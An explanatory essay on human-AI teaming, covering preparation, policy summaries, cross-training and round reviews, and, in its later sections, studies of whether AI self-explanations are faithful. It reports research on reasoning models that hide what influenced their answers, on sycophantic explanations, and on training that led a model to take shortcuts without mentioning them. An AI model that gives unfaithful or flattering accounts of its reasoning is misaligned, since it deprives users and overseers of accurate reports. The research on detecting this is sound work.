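These findings make sense if a conversation helps only when it saves more time than it takes. Suppose two partners stop work for 20 seconds to agree who does what, and this cuts the time needed for the rest of the job by 10 per cent. They come out ahead only if more than 200 seconds of work remain. At the start of an 80-second kitchen game, the agreement would save only 6 seconds, leaving them 14 seconds worse off. In a 25-minute household task, it would save about two and a half minutes, leaving them about two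 minutes ahead.

Dialogue is more worthwhile if one partner can keep working during the conversation, and less so if the user has to type. Its value also depends on what the partners already know. Gao and colleagues report that an AI's updates and clear statements of intention improve coordination, but that a team with shared mental models does not always need to communicate explicitly.

As a rough guide, dialogue suits work where a decision holds for a minute or more, such as household jobs, planning a search or supervising an agent that works in the background. Partners then have time to question a plan, correct misunderstandings and agree on a new one. If a decision holds for only 10 to 30 seconds, they have time for one short spoken question or correction. The orders in *Honor of Kings*, for example, last 20 seconds, which is enough time for "Three enemies there" but not for a discussion.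 When a player has to react within a few seconds, watching the partner's movements is usually faster than asking about them.

Partners who hold different information may have to talk even when time is short, as in the bomb game. They can save time by agreeing beforehand on names for the wires, so that neither has to ask which red wire the other means. In the kitchen, the user and the AI can both see the pots, so the user can wait until the end of the round to ask why the AI left one of them.

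## Getting to know the partner before the task and reviewing it afterwards

Users who learn about an AI partner before the first round, or save their questions for the end of a round, can think about what they learn without delaying the task. In the Minecraft experiment, builders had to look away from the house to read the robot's decision tree. Reading it beforehand would take no time away from building. Before the first round, users can also give the partner an odd command just to see what happens, since it won't affect their score.

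The drawback of learning the AI's strategy in advance is that the user has to remember it and notice when it applies. A rule they read ten minutes ago helps only if they recall it as the soup finishes, whereas a message such as "Fetching a dish" arrives when they need it.

### A document, a practice round or neither

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of preparing people for a fast surveillance game. In each four-minute round, a person flew one aircraft and a rule-based agent flew another. They had to classify targets as neutral or hostile, then identify the weapons of the hostile ones. They could classify a target from a safe distance, but they had to fly within range of its weapon to identify it. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better than the human's, so it made sense to leave the dangerous work mainly to the agent.

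In automatic mode, the agent decided whether to look for weapons and which quarter of the map to search. The person could also set these priorities or steer the agent by giving it points to fly to.

The 60 participants, nearly all of them experienced gamers, formed three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document about the agent's path planning, decision-making, strengths and weaknesses. Another played a practice round with the agent. The third learned only that the agent would help and how to command it. The first and third groups had a training round without the agent. Everyone then played four rounds and took a three-question quiz on what the agent would do in a given situation.

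| | Document | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1287 | 1295 | 1275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz score out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Correct: a near target or a distant cluster? | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Correct: will it make detours on the way to an area? | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| Correct: will it favour an area with six more targets? | 45% | 47% | 30% |

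The scores were almost equal, and the differences in the quiz were not significant (p = 0.37). The questions appear to have had two possible answers each, so guessing would average 1.5, the same as the unprepared group's score after four rounds with the agent. The last question concerned the agent's rule for favouring a quarter of the map, which it did only if that quarter had at least seven more unknown targets than the next, so six was not enough. Fewer than half of those who had read about the agent's decision-making got this right, which suggests that people may retain little of a document. Most participants considered the formulas behind the agent's automatic choices too complex to use during the game.

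A three-question quiz is a coarse measure, and even the unprepared group had spent 16 minutes with the agent before taking it. A quiz before the first round might have shown a larger difference.

Preparation did change how people played. Both prepared groups were more likely to send the agent to identify weapons, especially in the first two rounds. The unprepared group moved towards the same division of labour later, so preparation mainly helped people find it sooner. In interviews, 13 people said it had helped to know the agent's strengths and weaknesses, and nine of them had read the document. Twenty-three people said it helped to understand how the agent chose its path and targets.

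Reading also seems to have made people cautious. Many in the document group left all the weapons to the agent and stayed out of danger. A player who did this could earn about 600 points for identifying every target and 700 for finishing with full health. To score much higher, the team had to finish early, which earned 15 points for each second left. That required identifying every weapon, which the agent could not do alone in the time. Each health point was worth 70, so for a player who would finish early, losing one was worthwhile if it saved at least five seconds. The fastest team finished 84 seconds early and earned a 1,260-point bonus. But many players who took the risk lost more from damage than they gained, so caution prevented very low scores as well as very high ones.

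The document may have helped more than the averages suggest. Eight of the people who read it said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, and by the last round their group had the highest average score.

People who had practised with the agent were more willing to experiment. They used automatic mode more, particularly at first, and eight of them said it worked well, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people who had not practised with the agent avoided the mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to test it in a round that counted. Nargund and colleagues saw similar probing in hand-and-brain chess. But in the surveillance game, the practice group reported more effort and frustration than the others.

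Seven participants micromanaged the agent, steering it from point to point while neglecting their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or even lost the round. Others never sent the agent a command. Across all participants, the amount of control made no significant difference to the score, so the problem seems to be commanding the agent so much that participants stop flying their own aircraft.

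Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free exploration. This seems sensible, since readers learned how the agent worked and people who practised learned what they could trust it to do, but the experiment didn't test the combination. A shorter document might also be easier to use. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested written descriptions of how an AI behaves. In two of its tasks, people given both the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people given only the AI, so the descriptions may have added little.

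### Choosing a few revealing moments

To write a document about a partner, someone has to know how it works, which is a problem if its policy is a neural network. A policy summary instead shows the user a few recorded moments of the partner's behaviour, but choosing those moments is difficult. In the earlier example, only ten of the nearest-job cook's 100 decisions revealed that it would also serve soup. Five clips picked at random would miss all ten 58 per cent of the time.

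Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that looks for situations where the choice of action matters most. Many learned agents have an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward they can expect if they take action a in situation s and then follow their usual policy. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and worst of these values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

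Here are four situations in a kitchen, with invented values:

| Situation | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pots are cooking | Wait: 60 | Walk away: 59 | 1 |
| Cook and human meet in a passage | Step back: 58 | Step forward: 46 | 12 |
| Left soup ready, cook holding a dish | Collect it: 70 | Put the dish down: 51 | 19 |
| Right soup ready, cook holding a dish | Collect it: 72 | Put the dish down: 52 | 20 |

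The algorithm runs the agent through many games and keeps the most important situations it finds, up to a fixed number. Suppose it can keep two clips and already has the passage and the left-hand soup when it finds the right-hand soup. The new situation scores 20, so it replaces the passage, which has the lowest score. The user then sees two nearly identical clips of the cook collecting soup.

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, so the right-hand soup replaces the left-hand soup and the passage stays in the summary. Both versions include the steps just before and after each chosen moment, because a single frame would mean little on its own.

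To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three agents on a Pac-Man game for 200, 400 and 2,000 rounds, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and picked one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. The opening clips could be misleading, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

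In a second experiment with 48 people, the variant roughly quadrupled the odds of telling the two weaker agents apart, compared with the basic algorithm. It made no significant difference for the easier pairs. People's confidence did not reliably indicate how well they chose in either experiment.

These results show that well-chosen clips help people judge how good an agent is. They don't show that people can predict its next move, and the importance formula was not designed for that. Any user would expect a cook holding a dish to collect a finished soup, so a clip of this teaches them little, however much reward is at stake. Amir and Amir acknowledge other weaknesses in the formula. It relies on the agent's own estimates, which may be poor if the agent is badly trained. It also treats a situation as important if just one possible action would be disastrous, even if no agent would ever consider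 taking it.

### From clips to comparisons and text

Later researchers have tried other ways of choosing which moments to show. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared clips chosen by six criteria, used separately and together. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts eight works, each with its own definition of a critical moment. Showing the most important moments may not help someone choose between two agents, because agents of very different ability may act alike in them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) therefore proposes showing situations in which the two agents would act differently.

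The best clips also depend on how the viewer reasons. Someone who sees the automated cook fetch a dish may expect it to do the same whenever the scene looks similar. Another viewer may infer that its goal is to deliver soup quickly, and predict its next action from that. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues found in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) that people use different methods in different contexts, and that a summary chosen to suit the method can help them reconstruct the policy.

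A text summary saves viewers from having to find the pattern themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted recordings of 50 episodes into written descriptions of what an agent saw and did, then had a language model summarise its habits. One summary described an agent that moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, following the right-hand wall. Six graduate students who trained such agents wrote their own summaries for comparison. On average, the model's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82 per cent of the summaries' content. None of the students agreed with the model's claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

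In a test with 192 people, about three-quarters preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. But those who read the text were not significantly better at matching a summary to a video of the right agent than those who watched the clips.

Users with several automated partners also need to know who does what and in which order. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) build a diagram of tasks from recordings of all the agents. An arrow connects two tasks only if the recordings establish their order. For instance, if one cook chops lettuce while another fries beef, no arrow connects those tasks, but arrows lead from both to the finished burger.

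Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with summaries based on these diagrams, and 3.1 with a separate chart for each agent. The questions were about things like whether one task must always come before another, so they tested how well people could read the summary, not whether they could work with the team. In a second experiment, 21 people made better predictions from written explanations that distinguished what must happen first from what may need to happen first. Someone who knows that the order is uncertain can avoid making plans that depend on it.

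### Swapping roles

In cross-training, teammates swap jobs to learn what each other's work involves, whereas reading and watching leave users in their own role. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted this method from human teams and tested it on 36 people working with an industrial robot. The person placed screws and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was placed, while others preferred to place all the screws first. The researchers deliberately started the robot with a policy that differed from the person's preference.

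One group trained by swapping roles with the robot in a simulation. In ordinary rounds, the robot recorded what the person did in each situation and updated its estimate of what they would do next. In swapped rounds, the person did the drilling, and the robot increased the reward for each action it saw the person take:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r

Suppose the robot starts with a reward of 5 for waiting and 0 for drilling at once, and r is 10. If the person drills at once in a swapped round, the reward for drilling at once rises to 10. Leaving aside the effect on later rewards, the robot will now drill at once too. The other group never swapped roles and instead taught the robot by rating each of its actions as good, neutral or bad.

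After training, participants marked what they thought the robot should do at each stage. Their answers matched its policy 96 per cent of the time if they had swapped roles and 75 per cent if they had rated its actions. They then did the job with the real robot. Among 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one, those who had swapped roles waited 7.2 seconds, compared with 10.2 for the others, and moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds instead of 3.2. People who had swapped roles also trusted the robot more.

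The team clearly worked better, but the 96 per cent match could mean either that people had come to understand the robot or that the robot had learned to do what they wanted. The second explanation is probably more important, because people who swapped roles could demonstrate the drilling order directly, while people who gave ratings could only tell the robot whether it had done well. To test people's understanding, an experimenter would have to ask them what the robot will do when its policy differs from their preference. Still, a partner that has learned the user's own way of doing a job is easy to predict, at least until a situation comes up that they did not practise.

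### Reviewing a round

Military teams often hold an after-action review, in which members go over recordings of a mission alone and then together. They usually sort errors by whether the cause was perception, decision-making or execution. The same scheme would help a user work out why a dish was duplicated. If the automated cook mistook a half-full pot for a full one, the user should watch for other errors in what it sees. If it saw the pot correctly but ignored the user's position, the user should expect it to do so again. If it chose to fetch an onion but got stuck beside the dishes, the error was in execution rather than strategy.

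*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a review tool for people who build a house in Minecraft with an AI partner. The user sees two synchronised videos, one from their own viewpoint and one from the partner's. Marks on a timeline show where the partner made decisions, so the user can jump to a moment when its behaviour changed. A chat window beside the videos is connected to GPT-4.

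When the user asks a question, the tool sends the language model the current time in the video and two files. One describes the mission and how the partner makes decisions. The other is a log of what happened, including which branch of its decision tree the partner was using. The model cannot see the videos, so it has no record of anything on the screen that the log omits.

Gu and colleagues give the example of a partner that keeps chopping wood after the user has collected enough for the whole house. The user can stop the video there and ask which phase of its decision tree the partner was in. If the user learns that the partner gathers wood throughout that phase, they can plan around this next time.

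The tool is promising, but Gu and colleagues describe only a planned experiment, with no results from users. People would build a house three times, and some would use the tool after each attempt. The researchers would introduce random faults into the partner's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people could work out why it was behaving oddly, which is a stricter test than asking whether the review was helpful. They would also measure team performance and how smoothly the partners worked together.

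### Learning over repeated rounds

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews 77 reports on people and machines that learn from each other. It cites an account of co-learning as a cycle in which partners adapt to the task and each other, then communicate to sustain behaviour that works. Breaks between rounds suit the communication stage because partners can discuss a habit without interrupting it. One experiment in the review used perturbation training, in which teams practise on altered versions of a task to prepare for new ones. This might help people avoid learning a routine that works in only one kitchen.

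People can learn a good deal from repetition without preparation. The unprepared group in the surveillance game gradually found the better division of labour, and scores rose across sessions in Overcooked even for players who received no messages. But a rising score may only mean that people are getting used to the controls. In the cross-training experiment, the researchers tracked the robot's uncertainty about the person's next action, which fell further after three rounds of swapping roles than after three rounds of ratings. Nobody tracked the person's uncertainty about the robot in the same way, although a short prediction quiz after each round could have measured it.

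Learning over many rounds is harder if the partner changes between rounds, for example when users edit its rules or the developer releases an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied whether people can tell if an update has made an agent better. Over five rounds, 280 people watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its mistakes. The system then offered a new version that fitted their corrections. One group had to accept every update, and only 65 per cent of those updates improved the agent's average performance across 18 different grids.

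The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side before choosing between them. Some saw them on the grid where they had just corrected the agent, some on a random grid, and some on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the grid with the biggest difference chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for people who saw the grid where they had corrected the agent. Yet the second group felt more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see how their corrections changed the agent.

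## Whether the partner's account of itself is true

Preparation and review help only if the account of the partner is accurate, and SySLLM's written summaries, for example, were not always accurate. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the action, even if this makes the partner look bad. If an automated cook went for a dish because it mistook a half-full pot for a full one, the faithful explanation is "I thought the pot was full," even if "You looked busy" sounds more considerate.

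Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the decision was actually made. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models' explanations of their own decisions are highly plausible but questionably faithful. Knowing where an explanation came from gives a user some idea of how far to trust it.

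### Where explanations come from

Suppose the cook turns towards the dishes and the screen shows "The dishes are my nearest job." This sentence may come from the same program that chose the action, which compared the distances and put the result into a fixed phrase. The highlighted branch on the Minecraft robot's display worked similarly.

An explanation like this gives the comparison correctly but can still mislead the user. The cook may have measured the distances wrongly, or it may drop the job a moment later, like the cook in Counter Circuit that announced one task and did another. A language model can also introduce errors if it rewrites the program's record in friendlier words. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that it may over-interpret the record, omit parts of it or invent causes. They recommend restricting what the model can write and checking the result.

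Some language models can leave a similar record. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method in which the model translates a question into a short program, which a computer then runs. Anyone can see how the answer follows from the program. But the program does not show why the model translated the question as it did, and the method does not suit open-ended questions.

A second model may instead have inferred the reason by watching the cook. It might mistake the cook's most frequent job for its strategy, like the user who decided that the cook fills the pots and leaves the serving to humans.

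If the cook is built on a language model, it can write its own explanation, either as reasoning before it acts or as a justification afterwards. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such a model has no access to the internal process behind its decision, and generates the explanation the same way it generated the decision. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. Because these models tend to agree with their users, the cook may give the reason its user would like to hear.

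### Changing the input

A tester usually cannot see what produced a decision, but can change the situation and check whether the action and the stated reason change together. Suppose the cook fetched a dish and said the dishes were closer than the onions. The tester runs the scene again with one thing moved:

| Change | What the cook does | The reason it gives | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
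| Dishes moved further away than the onions | Fetches an onion | "The onions are closer" | Distance did affect the choice |
| Dishes moved further away than the onions | Fetches a dish | "A soup is ready" | The first explanation was false or incomplete |
| Human moved next to the dishes | Fetches an onion | "A pot needs an onion" | The human's position mattered, but the cook left it out |

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base a measure on this idea. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question that differed in one or two details. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is

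gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent, which is the share of their errors that the explanation removed.

The researchers tested 18 models, all since superseded, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Every model's explanations helped, with average gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The gains depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

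Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, which reduced the gains by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's explanation of itself therefore seems to contain a little information that an outsider cannot work out, but another model's explanation could provide most of the benefit.

Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed this principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

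Those predictors were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version. Explanations made predictions more accurate, both for people and for two language models. Justifications written after the answer helped the language models about as much as step-by-step reasoning did. An explanation can therefore aid prediction even if writing it played no part in reaching the answer. The explanations came from GPT-4 and other old models, and the study used general-knowledge questions instead of a shared task.

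Herrewijnen and colleagues think tests based on changing the input are unreliable for language models. The same input can produce different outputs, and a trivial edit such as removing a comma can change the answer. Suppose an AI cook fetches a dish in eight of ten runs of the same scene. Any two runs would differ 32 per cent of the time, so a tester who moved the dishes and saw the action change once would learn little. Running both versions many times solves this problem, but a model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the altered text is odd.

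Mayne and colleagues partly avoid the last difficulty by using real cases from existing datasets. They also checked how much randomness limited their results. For one of the two models they examined, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 91 per cent, while the model's explanations produced a gain of 35 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for only a small part of that model's shortfall.

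### What reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers often test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer by adding a hint to the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that the automatic grader expected it, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

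The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases, as judged by another language model. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 36% |
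| A professor favours this answer | 54% |
| The answer is in the question's hidden data | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 79% |

The hint about an earlier choice most resembles what happens in a team. A user might tell an AI cook, "You did the deliveries last time." If the cook then delivers and explains only that a soup was ready, the user won't learn that a passing remark can change who does what.

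Users may also see less than the researchers did, because many products show the answer but hide or shorten the reasoning. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 88 per cent of the reasoning but only 29 per cent of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just leave most of their reasoning, including the hint, out of a short answer. Either way, a user who reads only the answer gets a less faithful account.

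The rates depend on the judging method. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 83 per cent instead of 70. For the professor hint, it gave 97 per cent instead of 54, possibly because a model's reasoning can mention the professor without stating that the hint changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar point about word searches, since a model may mention the hint only when checking an answer it reached another way. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

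Models may report some influences and omit others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model might therefore leave out a user's good advice when it explains its success.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. In a small training run, penalising written reasoning cut mentions of shortcuts by 61 per cent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11 to 36 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes this result from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety work Dragan and Popa (2026) present in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

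Mayne and colleagues doubt hint tests will remain useful, because stronger models are less likely to fall for the hints. If a model never switches its answer, researchers have nothing to examine. Their own test avoids this problem, since even a perfect model should change its answer when the relevant facts change.

### When an explanation makes people too trusting

Even a faithful explanation can harm a team if it makes the user less critical. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, a problem called over-reliance. In the vehicle experiments, a detailed display helped students accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice.

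In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reply that explanations help when they are easy to check. On this view, people who accept bad advice are weighing the effort of checking against what they might gain, not simply being dazzled by the explanation.

Suppose the cook tells the user that a pot is full. If such reports are wrong one time in ten and acting on a false one wastes 30 seconds, checking saves three seconds on average, before counting the time spent checking. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it takes a one-second glance, but not if the user has to spend ten seconds crossing the kitchen. "The pot is full because I added the third onion" sounds convincing but doesn't make the report easier to check. "The pot is full, and its light is on" gives the user something to look for, so they might be able to check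 at a glance even from across the kitchen.

People may also look at the wrong parts of an explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who formed nine teams and competed with AI teammates. The players chose from 16 AIs, whose nicknames hid which models they used. The 24 matches had two kinds of question.

In the first kind, any human or AI could interrupt to answer, and a wrong answer could lose points for the team and bar it from trying that question again. Teams could mute an AI they distrusted, and they based that decision mainly on its recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting. But 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, when the AI might already have lost points for the team.

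In the second kind, the humans agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They could keep their answer or change it. Their first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent. Always picking the better of the two AIs' answers would have given 78 per cent, but nobody could do that without knowing the solution.

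The teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. When they had started out wrong and an AI had the right answer, they failed to adopt it 3.9 per cent of the time. That figure rose to 64.5 per cent if another AI agreed with their wrong answer. An AI's agreement can thus mislead people even when a correct explanation is on the screen beside it.

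To find out which explanations people chose, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each one and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether the humans picked it. The best predictors of a right answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76 per cent accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72 per cent). More superficial features, such as quotations (70 per cent) and overlapping words (63 per cent), predicted the humans' choices.

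The only feature among the six best predictors on both lists was how well the explanation grounded its answer in evidence. In one round, one AI agreed with the players and reported 95 per cent confidence. The other disagreed and reported 80 per cent, but cited the text of the question. The players trusted the citation, switched answers and were right.

These comparisons are only correlations. A language model rated understanding and coherence, and it may have rated some explanations higher because their answers were right. When players revised a guess, they cited an AI's explanation as the reason in only 4 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for agreement between the AIs. The study measured whether answers were right, but not whether explanations faithfully described how the AIs reached them. A quotation lets a player check that the clue exists, but the AI may not have used that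 clue to reach its answer.

Practice helped the teams choose between the two AIs. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams went from picking the right one 27 per cent of the time to 75 per cent over the tournament. They had seen the AIs succeed and fail many times, which an explanation alone cannot provide.

### Accounts that are useful but not quite true

A complete account of a neural network's decision would contain too many calculations for anyone to use, so any explanation a person can read during a task has to leave most of them out. People disagree about how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

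Some researchers judge an account by whether it improves prediction. Hong and Roth's results suggest that explanations can help people understand a model even when they are not strictly faithful. Mayne and colleagues go further and define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They argue that people should not discard models' explanations just because some are false.

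The opposing view is that people come to trust an account that is usually right, even when it is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that in high-stakes work a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation. They cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were incorrect.

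Whether a partly false explanation helps depends on how much time the correct predictions save and the false ones waste. Suppose that, without an explanation, a user correctly predicts 80 of the cook's 100 moves and waits to see the other 20. The cook then explains that it always takes the nearest job, which is true except when the user is blocking the way. The user now predicts 95 moves correctly but acts on a false prediction for the other five. If each of the 15 extra correct predictions saves two seconds, they save 30 seconds in all. The explanation therefore saves time overall if each false prediction wastes less than six seconds, as a brief detour might. If each wastes 15 seconds, the user would be better off without the explanation, even though they predict more moves correctly with it.

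Average accuracy cannot establish whether an AI teammate's account of itself is true. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, an average, may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. They also tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not hold for a model that has one.

The cook in this example could avoid most of the damage by adding a few words: "I *usually* take the nearest job, *unless you're there*." Users know when to be careful if a simplified explanation includes its limits, but they can't tell from an invented reason where it will fail.

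How faithful an explanation must be also depends on what the user wants it for. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to examine, not as a report of how it reached its decision. If a teammate refuses an order and says "Three enemies there," the player can judge whether that is a good reason without knowing whether it was the real one. But the player needs the real reason to predict whether the teammate will follow the order once the enemies have gone.

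A user who leaves an agent to work alone has fewer chances to examine its arguments before it acts, and agents sometimes change their plans after the user has approved them. Herrewijnen and colleagues think that explanations can still help people audit such an agent afterwards, but that high-stakes uses also need monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability. A separate log of the files the agent changed and the messages it sent would let the user check what the agent says it did, but not the reasons it gives.
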